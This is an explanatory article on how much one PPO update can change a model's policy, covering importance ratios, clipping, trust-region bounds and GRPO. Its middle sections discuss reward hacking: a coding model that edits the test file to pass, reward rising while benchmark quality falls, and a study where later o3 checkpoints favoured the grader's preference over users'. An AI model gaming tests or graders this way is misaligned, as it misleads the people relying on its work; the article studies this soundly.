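# How much a single PPO update can change a policy: importance ratios, clipping and trust regions

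## What happens in one PPO update, and how could it change a disposition?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's behaviour with a number, the reward, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Its role has since grown much larger, as developers use PPO and its variants to train chatbots on human preferences and reasoning models on mathematics and code.

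The "proximal" in PPO means "near". PPO trains a model on samples from a slightly older copy of that model, which works only while the two behave alike. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move far from the older copy before fresh samples arrive. It has given PPO a reputation for caution. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that clipping ensures "the policy cannot change too drastically in a single update". This could suggest that a model's habits and tendencies also change gradually under PPO, so that anyone watching would see a bad tendency coming. Whether that follows depends on what exactly the algorithm limits, which is easiest to see in one pass through the training loop.

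### One turn of the loop

The model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one).

An update begins with sampling, in which the training program runs the current policy and records each situation, the action the policy took and the probability it gave that action. One such run is called a rollout, and for a language model it is usually one complete response to a prompt. The copy of the policy that produced this batch of rollouts is called the behaviour policy, and its recorded probabilities stay fixed until the update ends.

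Next, the program estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action did than the policy's average in the same situation. The formula is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected total reward in s before choosing an action. If a policy solves a problem 30% of the time, and a solution earns 1 and a failure 0, a successful attempt has an advantage of 0.7 and a failed one has an advantage of −0.3. Without the subtraction, failures would count as 0, and the update would never directly lower their probability. Subtracting an average also makes the estimates less noisy without changing the expected direction of training. In the original PPO, a second network, called the value function, estimates V.

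The program then takes gradient steps, each of which changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. For each sampled action, the program computes the direction of parameter change that would make the action more probable and multiplies it by the action's advantage. The optimiser adds up the results and moves the parameters a short way along the sum. Actions with a positive advantage tend to become more probable, and those with a negative advantage less probable.

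The program can take many gradient steps on the same batch. It then makes the newest parameters the next behaviour policy, discards the old rollouts, and starts sampling again. This whole cycle is one update.

Running a value network beside a large language model takes a lot of compute and memory, because it is typically about as big as the policy. It is also hard to train, since the reward for a text usually arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no value network. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores them. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets that same advantage. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, each correct response has an advantage of +1.73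 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success gets more than twice the push. A mannerism that happens to appear in a correct response gets the same push as the step that solved the problem. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classes GRPO as a PPO variant because it keeps the rest of PPO.

The number of gradient steps in an update varies widely. For their robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues collected 2,048 timesteps, split them into minibatches of 64 and went through the whole set ten times, which makes 320 gradient steps per update with one simulated robot running at a time. Their Atari settings give 12. Lambert says one to four is common, and the *DeepSeekMath* model was trained with one gradient step per batch.

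Many papers use "step" and "update" interchangeably, which adds to the confusion. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports 10,400 training steps for its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, each a single gradient step on 512 responses. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and went through them once in 16 minibatches, so the run contained only about 650 updates. Over the run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

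PPO measures how far the policy has moved from the behaviour policy, so its allowance for change covers all 16 gradient steps of such an update together, or all 320 in the robot tasks. The next update measures change from the policy that this one produced.

### Learning from an older copy's samples

After the first gradient step, the policy being trained differs from the behaviour policy that generated the batch, so it would produce a different mix of actions. Drawing fresh samples after every step would solve this but take a great deal of compute, since a single response in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run could reach tens of thousands of tokens. Importance sampling, a general statistical technique, lets the program reweight the old samples instead.

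Suppose a policy can choose between two actions, X with a reward of 1 and Y with a reward of 2. The old policy chooses X 80% of the time, so its average reward is 1.2. A gradient step then raises the probability of Y from 20% to 40%.

| Action | Old probability | New probability | Importance ratio | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | −0.2 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | +0.8 |

Fresh samples from the new policy would have an average advantage of 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.2. But the batch came from the old policy, with about 80 X's and 20 Y's in every hundred samples, so its unweighted average advantage is zero. To correct for this, PPO weights each sample by the importance ratio, which is the new policy's probability of the sampled action divided by the old policy's. The ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for X and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for Y, so the 80 X's count as 60 samples and the 20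 Y's as 40. This matches the new policy's mix, and the weighted average advantage is 0.2.

The same calculation works for any quantity f that depends on the action:

average of f under the new policy = average of (new probability ÷ old probability) × f under the old policy

It holds because each action turns up in the old samples in proportion to its old probability, which cancels the denominator.

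The ratio in PPO corrects for old data and also measures how far the policy has moved. At the start of an update, the current policy and the one that generated the data are identical, so every ratio is 1. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* (Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras, 2021) points out that each ratio is then in the middle of the clip range, the interval around 1 within which PPO leaves the gradient unchanged, so clipping has no effect. If each update has only one gradient step, as in *DeepSeekMath*, clipping never has an effect, provided that the sampling and training software compute the same probabilities.

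Reweighting cannot help with actions missing from the batch. If the old policy chose Y once in a thousand times, about nine in ten batches of 100 actions would contain no Y, and no choice of weights could show that Y earns more reward. When a rare action does appear and its probability has since risen steeply, its large ratio can dominate the average. The ratio also corrects only for choices in situations the old policy reached. New choices lead to new situations, and trust-region theory is meant to bound the resulting error.

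The reweighted average also doesn't keep the new policy near the old one. In the example, it keeps growing as the probability of Y approaches 1, even if the estimate is based on very few samples of Y. Schulman and colleagues tested this unrestricted version on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. It averaged −0.39 because a very low score on one task pulled the average below zero. The clipped version, in which a sample stops contributing once its ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction its advantage favours, averaged 0.82.

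### Two measures of distance

A ratio concerns one action. To compare everything that two policies might do in a situation, researchers mostly use two measures.

Total variation (TV) is the share of probability that has moved between actions. It equals half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all actions, because the sum counts the moved probability twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. In the example, TV is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

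KL divergence is the average of ln(old probability / new probability) over actions drawn from the old policy. Here that is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.092. KL is zero when the policies agree and grows without limit as the new probability of one of the old policy's common actions approaches zero, whereas TV never exceeds 1. By Pinsker's inequality, TV² is at most half of KL (0.040 against 0.046 in the example), so an algorithm that keeps KL small also keeps TV small.

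TV also has a direct link to the importance ratio:

TV = ½ × average of |ratio − 1| under the old policy

This holds because multiplying an action's old probability by |new ÷ old − 1| gives |new − old|, the absolute change in that action's probability. Summed over all actions, these changes equal twice the TV. In the example, ½ × (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1) is again 0.2. The identity requires the old policy to give every action some probability, as language models do in practice.

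Queeney and colleagues used this identity to connect clipping to TV distance. Clipping removes the incentive for |ratio − 1| to exceed a chosen limit ε, often 0.2. If every ratio stayed within the limit, TV could not exceed ε/2, so with ε = 0.2 at most 10% of the probability would have moved. Queeney and colleagues warn that this connection between clipping and TV holds only when the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, is small enough, since early gradient steps can push ratios far outside the range. Qi and colleagues add that PPO checks one sampled token at a time, so it controls a noisy single-sample estimate of TV.

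If the TV between two policies is at most α in every situation, their actions can be sampled jointly so that they differ at most a fraction α of the time. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), the paper on PPO's predecessor TRPO, relies on this in its proofs. With α = 0.01, two versions of a language model sampled this way would pick the same token at least 99 times in 100, given the same text so far. Over 100 tokens, though, the chance that they differ somewhere can still reach 63%, and after the first differing token they are continuing different texts. A small TV per token can therefore still produce a large difference between whole responses.

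### What a reward strengthens

These measures show how much a policy has changed, but not what changed inside it. Reward affects a gradient step only through the advantage, which multiplies the direction that makes the sampled action more probable. In 2022, some AI alignment researchers concluded from this that reward strengthens whatever internal computation led to the rewarded action, and that nothing in the algorithm makes reward itself the trained model's goal.

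Suppose a coding model earns a reward whenever its program passes the tests. One response finds and fixes the bug, and another edits the test file. Both pass and receive the same positive advantage. The gradient strengthens the computations that produced each response, whether they were used for finding bugs or for getting around the tests. The update's broader effect on the policy therefore depends heavily on which responses the policy sampled in its rollouts.

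Critics reply that training will eventually favour a policy that works out what earns reward and does it, because that policy will outscore one that merely completes the task whenever completing the task doesn't earn the most reward. They add that a simple algorithm such as PPO can produce a network that plans for reward, much as evolution produced animals that plan without doing any planning itself.

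The disagreement has narrowed. In a December 2025 restatement, defenders of the reinforcement view granted that language models already have the concept of reward from pretraining when reinforcement learning begins, so reasoning about reward can occur early and be strengthened like any other reasoning. Both camps accept that training strengthens computations, but they disagree about which ones come to dominate.

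In 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure this by training models on invented documents. The documents said that the grader of the model's code rewards one way of writing a loop, while the user or OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The researchers then checked which style the models used. Copies of OpenAI's o3 from later in a reinforcement learning run used the style the grader rewards more often than earlier copies did. *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model from the same year, offers one possible reason. In it, more diverse training makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely to become dominant, even when that reasoning starts from a low probability. A toy model can't establish what happens in a real network, but the o3 result suggests that reinforcement learning can change something more general than skill at individual tasks.

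### Parameters, probabilities and dispositions

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones absent from training. Examples include admitting mistakes and looking for ways around the tests. The belief that PPO changes dispositions gradually conflates three changes that could each be small: those in the model's parameters, its output probabilities, and its dispositions.

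The size of a parameter change is a poor guide to the change in behaviour. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) covers eight language models and seven training algorithms. It found that a "rank-1" part of the parameter change, the simplest kind of change a weight matrix can undergo, recovered over 99% of the gains in reasoning performance.

Ratios, KL, TV and clipping all deal with output probabilities, which are closer to behaviour than parameters are. But the size of a change in these probabilities can be a poor guide to how much a disposition has changed. Suppose a single token in a 1,000-token response decides whether the model admits that its code failed. If the probability of admitting it falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, TV averaged over the response is only 0.0008, yet the model has gone from usually honest to usually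 dishonest on this point. A limit on average TV would allow this change, though a limit on TV at every token might not. Conversely, a model that starts writing "so" where it used to write "therefore" may show a large TV at those tokens without any change that a user would care about.

Situations outside the batch are a harder problem, because PPO computes ratios only for actions that the behaviour policy took on the training prompts. When a model trains on programming problems, PPO computes no ratio for how it would answer a patient's question or respond to a request to keep a secret. The same parameters produce those answers, so a gradient step on the programming problems can change them too. Dispositions may also be coupled, so that fine-tuning for one can elicit or suppress others. The LessWrong post *engineering the generalisation landscape of llms* calls this "trait entanglement".

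There is nevertheless a sound argument behind the belief. A disposition shows itself only in a model's behavior, which follows from its output probabilities. If an update barely changed any of those probabilities in any situation, it could not change a disposition much either. PPO is designed to impose a weaker limit, which applies only to sampled actions from training prompts and resets at every update. The question is whether that kind of limit on changes in output probabilities also limits changes in dispositions.

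## What does a trust region guarantee?

Reweighting does not correct for the different states that a new policy's actions lead to. Trust-region theory is used to work out how close two policies must be to keep the resulting error small. The field's term "conservative update" also comes from this theory, and means an update that moves only part of the way towards a policy that looks better, so that expected reward does not fall.

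### An exact formula and its approximation

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for how much better one policy is than another. They used discounted rewards, meaning that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, such as 0.99.

Imagine that the new policy takes one action and then hands control back to the old policy. The expected total reward changes by the average advantage of that action, because an advantage measures what one different action gains if the old policy acts from then on. If the new policy takes another action before handing back, the total changes again, by γ times that action's average advantage in whatever situation the earlier action led to. Letting the new policy continue indefinitely gives the performance difference identity:

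J(new) − J(old) = average over runs of the new policy of [A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …]

J is a policy's expected total reward, and A is the advantage relative to the old policy. The identity holds for any two policies, however different. But the average is over runs of the new policy, and training only has runs of the old one. Trust-region methods therefore maximise a surrogate objective, which uses the new policy's action probabilities in the states the old policy reached. The reweighted average in PPO is an estimate of this surrogate.

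The surrogate can be badly wrong. Suppose a writing assistant can put a joke in its opening, in its closing, or in both. The grader gives 1 for one joke, 0 for none and −3 for two. The old policy jokes 10% of the time at each point, which earns 0.15 on average. An update then raises both probabilities by the same amount:

| New probability of a joke | Gain predicted by the surrogate | Actual gain | Error |
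|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | +0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0.80 |

Under the old policy, only one response in a hundred contains two jokes, so adding a joke looks like a good idea at either point. Once the model jokes half the time at each point, a quarter of its responses contain two. The predicted gain grows in proportion to the change in probability, while the error grows with its square. A small enough step therefore improves the policy, provided that the surrogate predicts a gain.

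### The original meaning of "conservative"

Kakade and Langford wanted to repair a method called policy iteration. It estimates the value of every action under the current policy and then switches to the greedy policy, which always takes the action that looks best. If the estimates are off by up to e, this switch can lower expected reward by as much as 2γe/(1 − γ), which is 198e when γ is 0.99. They proposed moving only part of the way:

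new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × greedy policy

At each step, the agent follows the greedy policy with probability α and otherwise follows the old policy. Its first departure from the old policy happens in a situation the old policy would have reached, so the old samples give the right value for that departure. Errors come only from later departures, because earlier ones have changed the situations the agent reaches. The gain is therefore proportional to α, and the error is roughly proportional to α².

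They used this to derive a safe step size. Let R be the largest possible reward, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and R, and let G be the greedy policy's average advantage in the situations that the old policy visits. Setting α to (1 − γ)G/(4R) raises expected reward by at least G²/(8R). If γ is 0.99 and G is a tenth of R, α is 0.00025, so the new policy follows the old one 99.975% of the time and the guaranteed gain is R/800.

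The full algorithm, conservative policy iteration, estimates G from samples before every update and stops if the estimate is too small to justify an update. With a probability the user sets in advance, all of its updates raise expected reward.

Unlike PPO, the mixture also guarantees that the updated policy keeps the old policy's choice with probability at least 1 − α in every situation, including those absent from training. With a small α, no single update could overturn the model's behaviour at any one decision. But the mixture must keep the old policy alongside each new one, so after 100 updates it would consist of 101 networks.

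### The TRPO bound

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* extended the guarantee from mixtures to any pair of policies. Its proof replaces α with the largest TV between the two policies in any situation, and then replaces TV² with KL, which is always at least as large. The result is a lower bound on the new policy's expected reward:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × (largest KL in any situation), where C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)²

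Here L(new) is the old policy's expected reward plus the gain predicted by the surrogate, and A_max is the largest absolute value of the advantage over all actions and situations.

If every update maximises the right-hand side, the policy's expected reward never falls. At the old policy, the predicted gain and the KL are both zero, so the right-hand side equals J(old). Its maximum is therefore at least J(old), and the new policy's actual expected reward is at least as high as that maximum.

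The argument requires the exact advantage of every action, the full-size penalty, and the largest KL divergence over all states, including those not in the batch. TRPO, the algorithm people use in practice, meets none of these conditions.

### From the theorem to the algorithm

TRPO maximises the surrogate subject to a fixed limit on KL instead of subtracting the theorem's penalty, because the theoretical coefficient C would make updates tiny. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* used a limit of 0.01 in all its experiments. Replacing the penalty with a limit is enough to lose the guarantee. A policy within the limit can have a positive predicted gain that is smaller than the theorem's penalty, so its actual reward may fall.

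TRPO also limits the average KL over the situations in the batch, because limiting it in every situation would be impractical. Like TV averaged over a long response, this average can be small even if the policy changes a lot in one place. If one situation makes up 1% of the batch and the policy changes nowhere else, an average KL of 0.01 allows a KL of 1 there. That is enough for the probability of an action to fall from 0.9 to 0.24. The TRPO experiments included one comparison between limiting the average and limiting the maximum, on the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, with a policy of only six parameters. Limiting the maximum gave somewhat slower learning and otherwise similar results, but this is weak evidence about rare situations in a large model.

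The theorem also assumes exact advantages, whereas the algorithm estimates them from samples. *Reliable Critics* (Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the guarantees of conservative policy iteration and TRPO require accurate value estimates for every action in every situation, which is unrealistic when a neural network has to generalise from limited data. This criticism seems too strong for conservative policy iteration, because Kakade and Langford need the estimates to be accurate only on average over the situations visited, and their proof allows for sampling error. The criticism is fair for TRPO, whose derivation leaves out estimation error.

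Finally, TRPO solves its maximisation problem only approximately. It treats the surrogate as linear and KL as quadratic around the old parameters, computes a step from these approximations, and then shrinks the step until the surrogate improves and the KL limit holds. Without the shrinking, TRPO occasionally took steps so large that performance collapsed. PPO also drops the KL limit, and *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) proved that clipping does not replace it.

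### How loose is the bound?

The TRPO experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the penalty coefficient C equal to 4 × 0.99/0.01² × A_max, or 39,600 × A_max. At a KL of 0.01, the penalty is 396 × A_max. The surrogate's predicted gain is at most 100 × A_max, because the discounted weights 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on add up to 100. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that an update improves the policy if its KL reaches 0.01 in any state.

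A KL of at most 0.01 implies a TV of at most about 0.07, which limits the predicted gain to at most 14 times A_max. The predicted gain can exceed the penalty only if the largest KL is below about 0.000013, almost 800 times smaller than the limit TRPO uses.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proves a bound that uses average KL divergence, as TRPO does in practice. For an exact TRPO update with a KL limit of δ, expected discounted reward can fall by at most √(2δ) × γe/(1 − γ)², where e is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the new policy's average advantage over the old one. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, this is about 1,400 times e. But the performance difference identity already limits the fall to 100 times e, since each step loses at most e and the discounted weights add up to 100. At this γ, the new bound is tighter only when δ is below about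 0.00005.

These bounds are loose partly because they must hold for every possible environment. Kakade and Langford mention that one can construct a two-state example in which their bound is exact for every α. Simulated robot tasks seem to be further from this worst case. In the *Trust Region Policy Optimization* experiments, TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. A similar method with a fixed penalty, tuned to its best step size, never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward. Achiam and colleagues write that trust-region steps "usually" improve performance at every update. These results are good evidence that limiting KL is useful in control tasks, but they are experimental and may not carry over to a new kind of task.

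### Long responses

Language models are a new kind of task in an important respect. Their training usually has no discounting, so the reward at the end of a response counts in full. With γ equal to 1, the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the classical bounds becomes infinite. Qi and colleagues therefore derived a version for responses of at most T tokens:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ predicted gain − 2 × R_max × T(T − 1) × (largest TV at any token)²

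R_max is the largest absolute value the reward can take. The length of the response takes the place of the discount factor, because an early change can affect more later tokens in a longer response.

The joke example has two decisions and an R_max of 3, so the penalty is 12 × TV². Raising the probability of a joke from 0.1 to 0.15 has a predicted gain of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.03, so the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.02, and the actual gain is about 0.04. Raising it to 0.2 has a predicted gain of 0.10 and a penalty of 0.12, so the bound doesn't guarantee a gain, although the actual gain is 0.05. With two decisions, the bound is a little too cautious but still informative.

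With 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty is about 2,000,000 × TV², using the largest TV at any token. The penalty reaches 1, the difference in reward between always failing and always succeeding, when that TV is about 0.0007. In their training runs, Qi and colleagues block further movement at a token only when its estimated TV exceeds 0.15 or 0.2. If the largest TV were 0.2, the penalty would be almost 80,000.

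*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar figure for reasoning tasks. For responses of 4,096 tokens with a KL of at most 0.0001 per token, a hundredth of TRPO's limit, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 when the maximum reward is 1. The paper derives tighter bounds and proposes leaving out of the update any whole response that violates the trust region. Its bounds still depend on the largest divergence at any token, which clipping individual tokens can't control. Checking sampled responses also can't rule out a large policy change on responses that weren't sampled.

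Qi and colleagues also prove a bound whose penalty is 4 × R_max × (TV summed over the tokens of an average response). They consider it better suited to long responses because it avoids the T² term. The predicted gain can't exceed 2 × R_max × the same sum, since the average of |ratio − 1| at each token is twice the TV there. The penalty is therefore at least twice the predicted gain, so the bound can limit how far expected reward falls in an update but can never guarantee that it will rise.

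### A promise about training reward

If a developer used steps small enough for the theorem to apply, it would guarantee that expected reward in training does not fall. An update can meet that guarantee even by strengthening a bad strategy.

Suppose the earlier coding model passes the tests on 65% of its problems, 60% by fixing the bug and 5% by editing the test file. Training then shifts these figures to 50% and 25%. Expected reward rises from 0.65 to 0.75, which is an improvement in the theorem's sense, although the model now fixes fewer bugs and cheats five times as often. If the model chose among fixing, editing and failing in a single action, a KL limit of 0.01 would spread the shift over about five updates, and expected reward could rise in every one.

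Qi and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a small language model with a reward model, a second network that scores responses. They used their own PPO variant, which limits an estimate of TV instead of the ratio. The average reward rose from 51 after 150 training steps to 70 after 450. By step 150, the model's length-adjusted win rate had risen from 59% to 81% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another model judges responses to open-ended requests. Later versions had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking, meaning that the model found ways to raise its reward without doing the task better. The trust region kept training stable and the reward kept rising, but the theory doesn't cover whether a higher reward means better responses.

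Average reward over many situations can also rise while behaviour in some of them gets worse. Kakade and Langford designed their method for this case, in which the greedy policy chooses better actions in most situations but not all. Their guarantee covers expected reward from the situations where training runs start, as distinct from those where the agent will really start. They say that improving both at every update is impossible in general. A language model's reward on training prompts can therefore rise steadily while its behaviour on users' prompts gets worse.

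One remedy is to measure unwanted behaviour separately from reward. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm maximises reward while keeping one or more such measures below fixed limits. They had physical safety in mind, such as a factory robot that might injure people nearby while learning to assemble a product. The bound on how far a measure can exceed its limit has the same form as the bound on how far reward can fall, so at TRPO's usual settings it is just as loose. The remedy also works only for behaviour that the developer has thought of and can measure. In the coding example, the training program would need a reliable way to detect edits to the test file, and a developer who had one could stop rewarding those edits instead.

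## What does clipping do to the gradient of a single sample?

TRPO limits the distance between two whole policies. PPO instead changes how much each sampled action contributes to the objective, which is the number that the gradient steps try to raise. For an action with importance ratio r and advantage A, the contribution is

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

and the objective is the average contribution over the batch. On their robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues also tried setting ε to 0.1 and 0.3, which scored lower than 0.2 (0.76 and 0.70). The examples below therefore use a clip range from 0.8 to 1.2.

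### The clip and the minimum

The clip function leaves ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 unchanged, and replaces higher ones with 1.2 and lower ones with 0.8. Suppose an action has an advantage of +1, and training has made it 1.3 times as likely as it was. Its unclipped term, r × A, is 1.3, and its clipped term is 1.2. If the action becomes even more likely, the clipped term stays at 1.2, so this sample contributes no gradient to increase the ratio further.

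Clipping alone would also remove the gradient when the ratio falls too low. If the same action had become half as likely, its clipped term would be 0.8 and would stay there whether its probability fell further or rose slightly. PPO avoids this by taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. The unclipped term is 0.5, so the sample contributes 0.5, and that contribution grows as the action becomes more likely. The sample's gradient is therefore zero only when the ratio has moved past the clip range in the direction the advantage favours.

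*The Clipping Function in PPO* (Liu, 2026) shows that the formula simplifies to min(r × A, A + ε|A|). Each sample starts the update with a ratio of 1 and contributes A to the objective. The update can raise that contribution by at most ε|A|, which is a fifth of the advantage's size when ε = 0.2, but clipping does not limit how far the contribution can fall.

Because the minimum never exceeds r × A, PPO's objective is a lower bound on the reweighted average advantage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore calls it a pessimistic, conservative surrogate. "Conservative" refers to the estimate of how much the policy has improved, not to how much its behaviour has changed. This property is weaker than the one Kakade and Langford proved, because the reweighted average can misestimate expected reward, as the joke example showed.

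*Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a constant to each sample's contribution to the objective, which leaves the gradient unchanged and turns the contribution into a penalty. The penalty is |A| times the distance the ratio still has to move to reach a target, which is 1.2 for a positive advantage and 0.8 for a negative one. It is zero at the target and beyond. At the start of every update, each sample with a nonzero advantage therefore pushes its ratio from 1 towards an edge of the clip range, and nothing in the objective favours staying at the old policy.

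### When the gradient is zero

Let π be the current probability of the sampled action and π_old the recorded one. Only π depends on the parameters that training changes, so

gradient of r = (gradient of π) / π_old = (π / π_old) × (gradient of π) / π = r × gradient of ln π

The last step uses the rule that the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity. Multiplying by the advantage gives the gradient of the unclipped term:

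gradient of (r × A) = r × A × gradient of ln π

The gradient of ln π is the direction of parameter change that raises the action's probability fastest. It is multiplied by r × A, the sample's weight. The weight's sign determines whether the sample pushes the action's probability up or down, and its size determines how strongly. When the clipped term is the smaller one and the ratio lies outside the clipping range, the sample contributes a constant to the objective, so its weight is zero.

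| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | r × A | r × A | 0 |
| Negative advantage | 0 | r × A | r × A |

PPO practitioners often set the upper limit (clip-high) and the lower limit (clip-low) separately. The upper limit affects only samples with positive advantages and the lower limit only those with negative advantages, so a sample outside the clip range may still have a gradient.

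Four examples show what the table means in numbers. In each, the old policy gave the action a probability of 0.2.

| Advantage | Probability now | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.26 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| −1 | 0.14 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.60 | 3 | −3 | −1.2 | −3 | −3 |

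A sample with a weight of zero contributes nothing to the gradient of the clipped objective, but other samples still change the shared parameters, which can move this sample's ratio further outside the clipping range.

Sometimes other samples hold the ratio back instead. Take the earlier GRPO group with 4 correct responses out of 16 (advantages of +1.73 and −0.58), and suppose all 16 are equally long. Eight responses open with the same token, and three of those eight are correct. The token's combined weight is 3 × 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about +2.3, so it becomes more likely. Once its ratio passes 1.2, the three correct responses have zero weight, while the five wrong ones push the ratio back down with a combined weight of 1.2 × 5 × −0.58, or about −3.5. If nothing else moved the ratio, it would settle near 1.2.

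Liu proves more generally that if an action's sampled advantages include both positive and negative values, the objective is highest when the ratio is at one edge of the clipping range. This is the upper edge if the average advantage is positive and the lower edge if it is negative. A larger average advantage moves the ratio there faster but doesn't change where it stops. Clipping then comes close to imposing a real limit, but the batch has to contain the same action in the same state with advantages of both signs. This is common for the first token of a response and rare several hundred tokens in, because by then the responses have usually diverged.

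Because the clip depends on the sign of the advantage, it also matters which baseline training subtracts to obtain advantages. Liu shows that with clipping, unlike in ordinary policy-gradient training, the choice of this baseline, which is an average, can change which policy the objective favours. For example, an action with an advantage of +0.1 and a ratio of 1.3 has a weight of zero, but raising the baseline by 0.2 would change its advantage to −0.1 and its weight to −0.13.

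ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* reports that OpenAI's PPO code subtracts the average advantage of each minibatch. The sign of a nearly average action's advantage can therefore depend on which other samples share its minibatch. The effect is probably small, since such actions have small weights. A large comparison on control tasks, cited in the same article, found that normalising advantages in each minibatch made little difference to performance.

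### Strong and weak corrections

In the two examples with nonzero weights, the action's probability has moved the wrong way. The action with a negative advantage has become three times as likely, and its sample pushes the probability back down with a weight of −3. The action with a positive advantage has become half as likely, and its sample pushes the probability back up with a weight of only +0.5. Both weights had a size of 1 at the start of the update. Their size is proportional to the action's current probability, so the correction gets stronger as an action with a negative advantage becomes more likely, and weaker as one with a positive advantage becomes less likely.

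When an action has a negative advantage, the weight on its gradient can become very large because it grows with the ratio. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the ratio can be at most 1 divided by the old policy's probability of the action. That limit is 5 for a probability of 0.2 and 1,000 for a probability of 0.001. When the advantage is positive, clipping keeps the weight between 0 and 1.2 times the advantage.

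These weights come from importance sampling, which counts one sample as three if its action has become three times as likely. Three new samples would each have their own advantage estimate, but the reweighted sample uses one estimate three times, so any error in it is tripled. This matters most in GRPO, where a correct reasoning step gets a negative advantage whenever its response ends in a wrong answer.

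Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* that the ratio has lost its purpose in GRPO, because tokens don't have their own advantages for it to correct. It only determines how the response's credit is divided among its tokens. In a successful response, tokens that have become more likely get more credit, and tokens that have become less likely get less. In their example, the probability of a token in a correct response falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which reduces its weight to 1/9.

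That example overstates the problem, because the ratio is only one factor in the gradient. A language model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by a small amount raises ln π by (1 − π) times that amount, so the gradient with respect to the logit is r × A × (1 − π). With an advantage of 1, this is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 when the token's probability is 0.9, and 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.1 after the probability has fallen to 0.1. The gradient is as large as it was before the fall, but it is still weak compared with the 0.9 it would be without the ratio.

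The same factor reduces the correction for the suppressed action in the four examples. The push on its logit grows from −0.8 to −1.2, which is 1.5 times as large instead of 3 times. If the action's probability had risen from 0.001 to 0.003, the push would have grown almost exactly 3 times as large. The asymmetry is therefore largest for actions that were rare under the old policy and are still fairly rare.

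The experiments support the main complaint. When Wang, Liu and colleagues fixed every ratio in GRPO at 1, a 4-billion-parameter model reached about the same accuracy, and its entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, fell more slowly. They then inverted the ratio for tokens with positive advantages, so that a token whose probability had fallen got a larger weight instead of a smaller one, and capped the largest weights. This raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 63.3 to 65.7 for one model and from 53.5 to 59.3 for a smaller one. If the ratio made an important correction in GRPO, removing or inverting it should have made results worse.

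### Capping the large weights

Researchers had noticed the other half of the asymmetry, the large negative weights, much earlier. *Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics* (2019) reports that these weights destabilise training in control tasks, and adds an upper limit on the ratio for negative advantages. Ye and colleagues proposed a similar remedy, dual clipping, in 2020. It stops the contribution from falling below c × A, with c often set to 3. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) uses dual clipping to train agents that browse the web, because a single token that was unlikely during sampling could otherwise dominate a gradient step.

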